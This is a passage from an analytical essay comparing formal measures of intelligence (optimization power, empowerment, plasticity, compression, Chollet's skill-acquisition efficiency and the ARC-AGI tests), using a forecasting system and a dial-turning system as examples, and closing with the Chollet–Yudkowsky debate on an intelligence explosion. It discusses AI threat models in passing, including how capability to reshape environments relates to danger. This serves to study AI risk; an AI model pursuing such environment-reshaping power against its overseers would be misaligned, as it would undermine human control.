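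The obvious remedy is to replace the ranking with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. But adding 3 to every utility or multiplying them all by 5 leaves the preferences unchanged, so it should leave the score unchanged too. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a version based on work by John Wentworth in which extra bits are just extra units of utility, so doubling every utility would double the score.

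Another version measures every utility from the worst possible outcome. It then computes what share of the expected gain over that worst case comes, by default, from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. The score no longer depends on the arbitrary scale of the utilities, but it now depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome can't happen. Suppose each setting's utility equals its number. Setting 8 then accounts for a quarter of the expected gain over setting 1, and S scores 2 bits. If we add a ninth setting worth −1,000 that never occurs, S scores almost 3 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that a terrible but impossible outcome drives the score down. Under their formula, it instead pushes the score up toward the one based on ranking alone. In either case, an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score.

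They then list six conditions that a good measure ought to meet:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities produce only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
- Adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference.
- The score is zero if expected utility stays where it was by default.
- An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
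- A random choice between two actions scores the average of their scores.

They prove that any measure meeting all six conditions is just expected utility on some scale, so it adds no information beyond the utilities. They take this as moderately strong evidence that an interesting measure has to give up at least one of the conditions.

Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel discuss, gives up the last. It starts from "disturbance", a measure of how much an action affects the world regardless of anybody's goals. The optimization in a result is the smallest disturbance that could have produced a result at least as good. F disturbs nothing, so it scores exactly zero rather than 1.09. S's score depends on the measure of disturbance. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which gives different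 answers depending on which distribution comes first. S scores infinity in the order they use, because it makes seven possible settings impossible, and 3 bits in the other order. In either order, a system that disturbs nothing can't score above zero, however much it knows, so the proposal makes the dependence on intervention explicit.

### Empowerment

Optimization power needs a preference and an actual result. Empowerment needs neither. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv had proposed a measure of this kind of preparedness in 2005:

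Empowerment = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ), over all ways of choosing the n actions

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, and Oₙ is the observation that follows the last of them. I is mutual information, the number of bits someone would learn about the observation from being told the actions. The maximum means that we choose the mix of actions that makes this number largest. Engineers call the result the capacity of a channel, which here runs from the system's actions through the world to its sensors. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), empowerment ranges from zero, when the actions do nothing, to log₂ N bits, when the system has perfect control over N distinguishable states.

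The dial has eight positions. If a system chose one at random and then looked at the machine, the setting would show exactly which position it had chosen, so its empowerment is 3 bits. If the dial were less reliable, producing the chosen setting only 90% of the time and one of the other seven at random otherwise, the system's empowerment would be 2.25 bits.

S and F each have 3 bits of empowerment, provided that both can reach the dial and see where the machine ends up, even though F never touches the dial. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment measures what an agent could change, whether or not it is changing anything. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies empowerment to a person working alongside a robot, makes the same point about the maximum in the formula. The behavior that achieves this maximum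 is used only to score the situation, not to predict what the person will do.

Even without the maximum, when we look only at what each system does, the measure still doesn't distinguish S from F. S completely determines where the machine ends up, but it always takes the same action, so learning what it did today gives no information. The mutual information between its actions and the machine's setting is therefore zero. F also gets zero, because its forecasts don't affect the setting.

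Empowerment depends on an agent's sensors as much as on its actions. If S couldn't see the machine, its empowerment would be zero, even though it would still put the machine in setting 8 every day. This dependence suits one of the measure's original purposes, explaining what motivates an organism, because an animal can't use control that it can't perceive. For a threat model it is a serious gap, because a system can do a lot of damage that it never observes.

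Empowerment is also a poor measure of understanding. Disconnecting the dial would take both systems from 3 bits to zero without making either one less intelligent. An expert in a sealed room has almost no empowerment, far less than a fool at the controls of a power station. Salge and colleagues report that Klyubin and his coauthors thought the same formula could cover money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium.

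### Plasticity

Empowerment measures how much a system can influence its environment, and one can also measure the influence in the other direction. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define a system's plasticity as how much its observations can influence its later actions, also measured in bits. They calculate it using directed information, a form of mutual information that counts only the influence of earlier events on later ones. Since an agent and its environment just exchange signals, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa.

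This measure does distinguish F from S. S does the same thing whatever it observes, so its plasticity is zero. F's announcement depends on the gauge. If the gauge has eight equally common readings and each leads to a different announcement, F's plasticity is 3 bits a day.

Still, plasticity does not measure understanding. A system that misread the gauge and always announced the wrong setting could have the same plasticity as F, because its announcements would depend on the readings just as much. A system can also learn a task and have no plasticity. Abel and colleagues show that plasticity is zero in any fully deterministic environment, where the observations could not have been otherwise. Legg's task of giving the digits of pi is deterministic, so even a system that learned it perfectly would have zero plasticity. Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures how observations affect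 a system's memory or internal state, which would also cover a system that learns without showing it.

Abel and colleagues also prove that the two quantities compete. For a given agent in a given environment, over the same stretch of time,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ m

where m is roughly the number of bits that the observations could carry over that stretch, or the number that the actions could carry, whichever is smaller. Empowerment here is the version without the maximum, which looks at what the agent actually does. At the limit, an agent with as much of one as possible has none of the other.

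They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at the far left, the lever does nothing and a coin toss determines whether the light is on. The mouse can learn something new at every step, but it has no control over the light. At the far right, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse can no longer learn anything about the coin from the light. In the rooms in between, the light depends partly on the lever and partly on the coin.

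The theorem's limit applies only when both quantities cover the same period, so it doesn't imply that a system that learns a lot must be harmless. The mouse could study the coin on the left and then walk to the right, and F could watch the gauge for a year and turn the dial the next day. Abel and colleagues say that agents may alternate between phases of high plasticity and high empowerment.

They also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. Neither F nor S would then be an agent, judged by their actual behavior, because F has no influence on the machine and nothing influences S.

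### Knowing much and doing little

The scores for the two systems vary widely, although nothing about the systems changes from one row to the next.

| Measure (bits) | F, which forecasts | S, which turns the dial |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization power, if higher settings are better | 1.09, the same as with no system | 3 |
| Garrabrant's measure | 0 | 3 or infinite |
| Empowerment | 3 | 3 |
| Information from its actual actions to the setting | 0 | 0 |
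| Plasticity | up to 3 | 0 |

The measures in the first two rows don't register a system that understands much but does little. Its empowerment score can be anything, depending on what it is connected to. Plasticity shows that it responds to the world, but not whether it is right about anything. These limitations aren't flaws when measuring how much has changed or could change, but they become flaws when someone uses the scores to measure intelligence and then infers from them what goes on inside the system.

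*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a forum post arguing against Yudkowsky's view of how AI catastrophe would unfold, holds that the kind of intelligence people fear is dangerous because it provides the capacity to optimize the world. It suggests measuring this "intelligence power" as the mutual information between an agent's possible actions and future observable states. That is very close to empowerment, which is the maximum of such mutual information over the agent's ways of acting. The post then argues that a high value requires a lot of computation, because it can only come from predicting the consequences of one's actions. But a dial with eight distinguishable settings gives the full 3 bits to any system that can turn it and see the result, even if the system predicts nothing. Using those 3 bits for a purpose in a complicated environment probably would take a good model of the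 world. Abel and colleagues allow for something like this, because the maximum can be taken over only those ways of acting that fit within a system's memory and computing power. The post's conclusion about computation may therefore be right for many real systems, but it needs evidence, which the definition can't supply, about how hard those systems' environments are to control.

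## Intelligence as prediction and compression

One way to find out whether a system is right about the world is to score its forecasts. A standard score is log loss:

loss = −log₂ (probability the forecaster gave to what happened)

Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster loses 1 bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of one half, 2 bits if one quarter, and nothing if it was certain and right. Its forecasts can be used to encode the outcomes, and the length of that code is within a few bits of the forecaster's total loss. Defining intelligence as good prediction is therefore close to defining it as good compression.

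### From forecasts to codes

System F gives 90% probability to its top guess. If it spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining seven settings, it loses 0.15 bits on days when its guess is right and 6.13 bits on days when it is wrong. The average is about 0.75 bits a day. A forecaster with no information, which gives each setting a one-in-eight chance, loses 3 bits every day.

The score depends on confidence as well as accuracy. If F gave its top guess a probability of 99% but was still right on only 90% of days, its average loss would rise to 0.96 bits. A system that misread the gauge and gave 90% to a wrong setting every day would lose 6.13 bits a day, about twice as much as the forecaster with no information.

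Suppose the owner wants to send a colleague a record of 100 days of settings. At three binary digits per setting, this takes 300 bits. If the colleague already has the gauge readings and a copy of F, about 75 bits are usually enough.

The method is arithmetic coding. The owner starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into eight parts, one for each setting, each as wide as the probability F gave that setting on the first day. The owner keeps the part for the actual setting, divides it according to F's forecast for the second day, and so on. Each day the interval shrinks to 90% of its width if F's top guess was right, or to about 1.4% if it was wrong. After 90 right guesses and 10 wrong ones, the interval is about 2⁻⁷⁵ wide, so it takes about 75 binary digits to specify a number inside it. The colleague can make the same divisions and use that number to recover the settings. *Language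 Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains that with exact arithmetic the code is never more than about two bits longer than the total log loss, however long the record is.

The conversion also works in reverse, so every compressor is a predictor, though it may be a poor one. To predict the next letter of a text, one can compress the text with each possible next letter attached and halve a letter's probability for every extra bit it adds to the compressed file. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. Gzip continued a passage about the House of Lords with near gibberish, while the language model Chinchilla continued it in plausible English.

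One objection to equating compression with intelligence is that a program can make a .zip file without understanding a word of the text. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) responds that compression always reflects sensitivity to some structure, but does not by itself determine what the system understands. The paper contrasts the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a stenographer, who both compress but differ in the predictive power they get from it. A .zip program is closer to the stenographer, since it exploits repetition in the text rather than regularities in what the text describes.

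### An ideal predictor and a practical contest

The ideal case is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It combines the forecasts of every predictor a computer could run and gives a predictor whose program is n bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Predictors that predict accurately gain weight as data arrive.

Suppose F's rule takes 1,000 bits to write down. The mixture includes F with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the probability it gives to any record is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the probability F gives. The mixture's total log loss on the same gauge readings therefore never exceeds F's by more than 1,000 bits, which averages to at most 0.1 bits a day over 10,000 days. The same guarantee holds for every other computable predictor, with that predictor's program length replacing the 1,000 bits. No computer can carry out the full calculation. Solomonoff induction amounts to AIXI's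 prediction method without its rule for choosing actions.

Hutter sponsors a practical version, the Hutter Prize, which rewards people who compress the first gigabyte of Wikipedia further than anyone before them. The prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* argues that intelligence is a slippery concept but "file sizes are hard numbers". As of April 2026 the record was about 110 megabytes, or 11% of the original. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it with a program called *fx2-cmix*, which won its prize in October 2024. The measured size includes the decompression program, so contestants can't gain anything by storing the text inside it.

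### Language models as compressors

A language model is trained to reduce its log loss on text, so in effect it is trained to compress. Delétang and colleagues tested how far this ability extends, using a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text (the Hutter Prize file), grayscale image patches and recorded speech. They cut the data into 2,048-byte pieces for the language models and converted the images and sound into text characters.

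| Compressed size, as % of the original | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG, made for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, made for sound | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small model trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, with its own size included | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

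The paper's abstract gives somewhat better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech, but the ranking is the same. Chinchilla was trained mostly on text, yet it compressed images and speech better than the formats designed for them. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to pick up patterns from the earlier part of each piece of data. The small model compressed Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of the images and speech, so compression also reflects the difference between narrow and general competence.

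The last row looks absurd because the model is about 140 times as large as the data. Whether to include the model's size depends on the question. Leaving it out measures how well the trained model predicts, but would also give a near-perfect score to a program that had memorized the file. Including it penalizes the system for knowledge stored in advance, so a large model can score better only on terabytes of data or more.

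Another way to guard against memorization is to use text newer than the model. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how many bits per character 31 public models needed to encode recent web pages, program code and mathematics papers, and compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, with a correlation of −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area. A straight line predicted the average scores to within about 3 percentage points.

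Compression predicted scores well only when the text matched the skill being tested. How well a model compressed web pages, for example, was a much weaker guide to its mathematics scores. Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which haven't yet had the further training that turns them into assistants, because that training makes models worse at predicting arbitrary text. They left one family of models out of the mathematics comparison after finding signs that its training data included benchmark questions.

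They used benchmark scores to represent intelligence, citing Hutter's definition by goals, so their result is evidence that two of the five definitions rank these models similarly. But on these benchmarks, the models only had to produce answers or pieces of code, not change their surroundings and deal with the consequences. The agreement therefore covers only a small part of goal achievement.

### Later corrections

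The linear relationship did not hold for code. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found no clear relationship when they repeated the comparison with newer coding models. They then gave each model a little extra training in the expected answer format, added more programming languages and kinds of task, and measured compression on code from recently created projects. With these changes, compression in bits correlated strongly (−0.956) with the logarithm of the benchmark score. Each equal saving in bits therefore multiplies the score instead of adding a fixed number of points, so the same small saving adds the most points for the best models. Scores on single tasks fitted this curve less well than the average score did. Compression still seems to be a good guide to overall coding ability, but the relationship depends on how researchers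 prepare the models and choose the tests.

*Information Capacity* (2025) divides the savings from compression by the logarithm of the computation a model uses, much as Yudkowsky divided optimization power by resources. It also adjusts the savings so that large and small models in the same series score almost equally. The resulting score measures how efficient a series is rather than how well a particular model predicts.

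A more basic problem is that log loss treats all bits alike. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) studies how far a large model's answers can be compressed when they are passed to a smaller one. With 10 bits or fewer, the smaller models made up 23–72% of the difference in performance on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. The paper reports compression more than 100 times stronger than that of Delétang and colleagues, but the comparison is loose, because 10 bits can preserve some of an answer's usefulness but not its wording. A few bits can evidently matter far more than the rest, and identifying them requires knowing what the answer is for.

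Low loss can also mean that there was little to learn. If S controls the machine, anyone can forecast setting 8 every day and have zero loss. A file of random passwords produces a high loss no matter how good the forecaster is. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the unpredictable part of the data from epiplexity, the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. The paper estimates epiplexity roughly by adding up, over the whole training run, how far the loss is above its final value.

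In their experiments, some ways of ordering the same data led to a higher training loss but better performance on unfamiliar tasks. They also point to AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games and the learning procedure are short, so by the usual measures of information AlphaZero learned almost nothing, which is plainly wrong for a system with limited computing power. A single loss figure is therefore an incomplete measure of what a system has learned, though this doesn't undermine log loss as a measure of forecasting.

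### Predicting and benefiting

Chen argues for defining intelligence as prediction because definitions based on goals or adaptation don't explain how a system chooses what to do. A system can choose by predicting where each action would lead, and without predictions it would act more or less at random. Chen adds that many intelligence tests involve finding the next item in a sequence, and that forecasts are comparatively easy to check.

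Defining intelligence as prediction leaves out how well someone acts on a forecast. If two people expect rain but only one takes an umbrella, the definition makes them equally intelligent because they predict equally well. It would also make weather and earthquake forecasting systems intelligent, which Chen counts against it because most people wouldn't describe them that way.

Chen defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Chen calls the second half gainability, which consists of thinking of possible actions and judging the value of the states they lead to. In one of Chen's examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves oil presses in advance and makes a fortune renting them out. Both made the same forecast, but the second person has more gainability.

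Gainability brings action back into the definition, but the action needn't change what the system predicts. For example, a person who expects rain can benefit by taking an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain. A system that read the gauge and placed winning bets on the machine's setting could meet both halves of the definition without touching the dial. F meets only the first half, since nothing in its description lets it benefit from being right. S may get the setting it prefers, but it doesn't meet the definition either, because it predicts nothing.

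Chen also requires the system to be motivated to gain benefits, whether for itself or for others, such as family. This requirement matters more for threat models because it puts a propensity into the definition of an ability. Every intelligent system would then want something by definition, but someone arguing that advanced AI systems will have goals would still need evidence from the systems themselves.

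The requirement may also explain why Chen concludes that today's AI agents aren't truly intelligent. Chess programs, which Chen uses to illustrate the valuing of states, also generate possible moves, so machines can clearly have both components of gainability. Such programs might lack a stake of their own in the result, but a system without one can still be very good at choosing actions for somebody else.

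### Active inference and the dark room

Chen adds action to prediction as a second ingredient. Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, instead tries to derive action from prediction. It holds that organisms act so as to keep a quantity called free energy low. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives the formula:

free energy = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

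- q(s) is what the system currently believes about the hidden state of the world, s.
- p(s | o) is what it ought to believe, according to its own model, after the observation o.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise.
- −ln p(o) is the surprise of the observation, which is simply its log loss with a natural logarithm in place of base 2.

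A system can reduce the first term by revising its beliefs. For a given model, the second term depends on what the system observes, which it can change by acting. Suppose a system firmly expects setting 8, but the gauge points to 3. It can change its forecast to 3, as F would, or turn the dial to 8, as S would. Either way, its prediction probably comes true. A prediction-error score does not distinguish between the two unless somebody also records who turned the dial.

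Language models in the compression experiments could achieve their low loss only by predicting the text well, because it already existed and they could not alter it. A system that can influence its environment may instead achieve low loss by controlling that environment.

This leads to the dark room objection. If organisms want to avoid surprise, why don't they find a dark, unchanging room and stay there? In 2012 Thornton, Friston and Clark wrote about the puzzle as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since repeated the objection and concluded that "there's more to life than that".

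The usual reply is that surprise depends on what a system expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that evolution and experience give animals expectations, such as not being hungry or thirsty, so being shut in a dark room would greatly surprise most of them. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the book with that title, gives Godfrey-Smith the same reply and adds that these expectations differ between species and individuals.

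Sun and Firestone objected in 2020 that replies of this kind could make the theory untestable, since one can always say that an animal expected to do whatever it did. Seth, Millidge and colleagues answered in *Curious Inferences* that an agent trying to reduce error over the long term has reason to leave the room and explore, even if this means more surprises at first. Their mathematical version of the theory includes a term that rewards gaining information, and it yields testable predictions, for example about eye movements. They concede that it may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry, and that the general principle is a framework rather than a testable hypothesis.

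The second reply seems incomplete without the first. If the room will always be dark and the agent will never leave it, the agent can learn little that would reduce its later errors. The room is a bad place because the agent needs food, water or company, which the theory represents as expectations. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the role of preferences explicit. Minimizing free energy leads an agent without preferences to form accurate beliefs about its environment, and leads an agent with preferences to seek the observations it prefers. The theory can therefore describe either a passive observer or an agent that remakes its surroundings, depending mostly on the expectations that a designer or evolution has built in.

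### The same forecasts with different effects

Suppose the owner makes two copies of F. One sends its forecasts to a screen that nobody reads. The other's forecasts open and close a floodgate downstream. The machine is equally unaffected by both, and both lose 0.75 bits a day, but one of them could flood a village. Nothing in their forecasting scores reveals the difference, which comes entirely from what the owner connected them to. (Forecasts that influence the very thing they forecast raise a further difficulty.)

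A low loss may not even show that a system has learned how to intervene. F may have been trained only on days when nobody touched anything. The gauge might be measuring something inside the machine, or its needle might be driving the machine. F would forecast equally well in both cases, but moving the needle would change the setting only in the second. To test whether F has learned the difference, the owner would have to include days when somebody moves the needle or turns the dial. F could still score well on those days without moving or turning anything itself.

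If F could predict what would happen at each position of the dial, a simple program could use F for control. The program would compare the predictions with what somebody wants and turn the dial to the position with the best predicted outcome. F's predictions would be just as accurate as before, but they would now affect what happens.

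## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its priors (its built-in knowledge), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Under this definition, System F's intelligence depends on how it gained its forecasting skill. F's forecasts are equally good whether it worked out the gauge from a month of readings, needed ten years of them, or was built by an engineer who already knew how the machine works.

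Chollet leaves skill itself out of his definition because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A program can do well at almost any task its developers know about in advance and still be unable to do a new one. He wants the definition to give researchers a useful goal, which is roughly what Carnap asked of an explication, and he doesn't present it as the only correct definition of intelligence.

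### The formula

For tasks that a system either learns well enough or doesn't, the score is

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value someone places on reaching it.
- C is a course of practice that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers all such courses, so a system that succeeds only some of the time scores less.
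- P is the system's priors. Take the shortest program that solves the task. P is the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies.
- E is experience, the relevant information in the practice that is new to the system, divided by the length of the same program.
- GD is generalization difficulty. It is the share of the program still missing from the starting system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in practice, taken together.

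Suppose two systems, Quick and Slow, learn a card game to the same standard. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long, and both systems start with 200 of those bits, perhaps because they know what a deck of cards is. Each hour of practice offers a system 40 relevant bits that it doesn't yet have. Quick reaches the standard in 20 hours. Slow needs 95 hours because it misses most of what it sees, and the facts it missed count as new each time they reappear. Half of the solution goes beyond what practice alone would demand. For simplicity, ω × θ is 1 and both systems are certain to succeed.

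A third system, Preloaded, starts with 950 of the 1,000 bits and picks up the rest in a little over an hour.

| | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Generalization difficulty (GD) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Preloaded | 0.95 | 0.05 | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 |

All three play equally well. Quick scores four times as high as Slow because it made better use of what it was shown. Preloaded practiced least but scores lowest because it had almost nothing left to learn.

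The formula gives an odd result when the test is just like the practice. The shortest program that was perfect in practice also passes the test, so GD and the score are both zero, however quickly the system learned. Chollet disagrees with the compression account here. He argues that the shortest rule that fits the past discards details that could matter later. In his example, the point −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". A very short rule, "true if above zero", fits both but gets −0.1 wrong, because that point is "true". A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would get it right. If −0.1 had been "false", the short rule would have been right and the other program wrong, so the example shows only that simplicity can mislead.

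Like universal intelligence, the score depends on program lengths that no algorithm can compute in general, so researchers can only approximate it. It also depends on which tasks someone includes and how they value them, which Chollet openly accepts. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a universal scale and measures machines against tasks that matter to people, arguing that human intelligence is itself specialized. For instance, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. This choice risks introducing selection bias into a threat model, because a system would get no credit for quickly learning things no human can do.

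### Why F and S have no score yet

Chollet separates the "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, which performs the task, and he attributes intelligence only to the first. F and S, as described so far, are skill programs. A learner might have produced F from only a few weeks of readings, or an engineer might have written it out in full. S might be a weight hung from the dial, or a very efficient learner might have settled on it after trying the dial a few times in different conditions and finding that setting 8 worked best. In that case, the learner behind S could be more intelligent than the learner behind F, even though F's behavior looks much cleverer.

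To score either one, we would need to know what its learner started with, what it saw, and how the later days differed from the days it practiced on. If the gauge always worked the same way, a learner would score zero for mastering it, even overnight.

### From puzzles to games

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with, about objects, numbers, shapes and goals. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private set of puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The program that won the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of handwritten operations. The best entry in the 2024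 competition scored 55.5%, helped by extra training during the test.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format but used rules with several interacting steps, so a typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds.

A high score on these puzzles is evidence of efficient learning only if the system hasn't already practiced on very similar ones. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, argues that leading models probably had practiced on such puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's color code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt didn't mention it. Developers can also generate and check millions of similar puzzles for a model to train on. In Chollet's formula, such a model has a large E or P, so its intelligence is lower than its score suggests.

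ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them in half the length of two separate programs. The score depends on how many actions a player needs the first time it plays a game, relative to the number humans need.

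*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that in a July 2025 preview of the test, more than 1,200 people played over 3,900 games and mostly succeeded, while the best AI system scored 12.58%. When the full test came out, the leading AI models scored below 1%. By late July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%, and in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100%. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except those in the last column, which Faisal reports.

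| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, listed score | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

One set-up preserves a model's reasoning between moves, while the standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes. OpenAI found in July that its GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high with retained reasoning and a feature that condenses long histories (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Chollet's definition includes memory in intelligence, so it seems best to treat the two set-ups as different learners that share a model.

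A system can learn a new skill without changing its underlying model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training on the test games. Its agents try a few actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files that they consult later.

### Whether ARC-AGI-3 rewards intervention

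Chollet's formula for intelligence covered both passive and interactive tasks from the beginning. Each task includes a rule for how the test-taker's response changes the state of the task, and his examples included chess and the video game *WarCraft III* as well as the grid puzzles. The definition itself therefore hasn't moved toward intervention, although ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the first two ARC-AGI tests as measuring "passive fluid intelligence", in contrast to adapting to interactive environments.

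ARC-AGI-3 gives players higher scores for changing the game fewer times, so if anything, its scoring discourages environment modification. OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline when it kept its reasoning between moves, and ARC Prize treats this as a sign of how little experience it needed. Only inputs that affect the game count as actions. Reasoning and tool calls don't count, even though writing a file also changes the system's environment in the broad sense. Computation doesn't count either, though it cost about $19,000 in the run that scored 99.9%. In 2019, Chollet listed computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that one might want to measure.

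But a player gets credit only for winning, so one who worked out every rule and then made no moves would score zero. Players must also gather their own evidence. Everyone who attempts a grid puzzle sees the same examples, whereas a player who presses the wrong keys in a game may learn nothing. Choosing informative actions is a skill that a static test can't measure. The score combines the actions spent on finding out how the game works with those spent on winning, so we can't tell from it which of the two went well.

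The Foundation claims more for the test than its scores can support. It lists "goal-setting" as a component of intelligence and says that the player must choose a target from its "own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". But the designers have fixed the winning condition, and the player has to discover it. A perfect score therefore shows that a system can infer an aim somebody else chose, not that it has aims of its own. Overall, the new format changes how researchers observe learning and which skills they test more than it changes what Chollet means by intelligence.

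### Chollet and Yudkowsky on an intelligence explosion

Two years before publishing this definition, Chollet used a different idea of intelligence to dispute the well-known risk claim that an AI system slightly better than people at general problem-solving would design a better system, which would design a better one still, until machines were far beyond human intelligence. Chollet's essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017) argued that intelligence is situational. In the summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a brain is one piece of a larger system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture, and the environment is currently the bottleneck. Improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little.

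Chollet supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He also argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might not even learn to move that body, and that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence.

Yudkowsky replied point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published. The theorem's average includes worlds in which a thousand heads in a row say nothing about the next toss, and we don't live in one of those. In a world with patterns, some methods are plainly more general than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession works for a coin with any bias, because after M heads and N tails it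 gives the next head a probability of

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the estimated probability of heads is about two thirds. A person can do better still by noticing that heads and tails alternate, and Solomonoff induction would be more general than the person.

He thought the octopus didn't matter much, since people can learn to drive cars and fly airplanes even though they didn't evolve to do either. As for culture, he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which took three days to teach itself to play the board game Go far better than any human, without studying human games.

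Yudkowsky's answer to the theorem seems right, and Chollet concedes much of it in his 2019 paper. He still cites the theorem, but notes that the tasks that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks. He also says there is no reason in principle to think human learning efficiency is the upper limit.

The bottleneck argument is harder to settle because it depends on what "intelligence" covers. If the word covers a person's surroundings, then almost by definition a better brain in the same surroundings can't become vastly more intelligent. The definition again builds in a conclusion, this time a reassuring one. If the word covers only the learner, as in Chollet's later formula, the claim could be tested with evidence of how much more a better learner could do with the same laboratories, data and colleagues.

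Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet holds that large differences in cognitive ability go with large differences in the ability to shape the environment. His examples of generality are mostly about predicting coins, which doesn't establish this claim because predictions don't change how coins land. He also compares humans with chimpanzees, which supports his case, and the civilization of 2017 with that of 1517, which arguably supports Chollet's. People in 1517 had much the same brains as we do, but they couldn't have recognized a design for an air conditioner because they lacked five centuries of accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky was only checking whether Chollet's arguments worked, though, and he said that he wasn't making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

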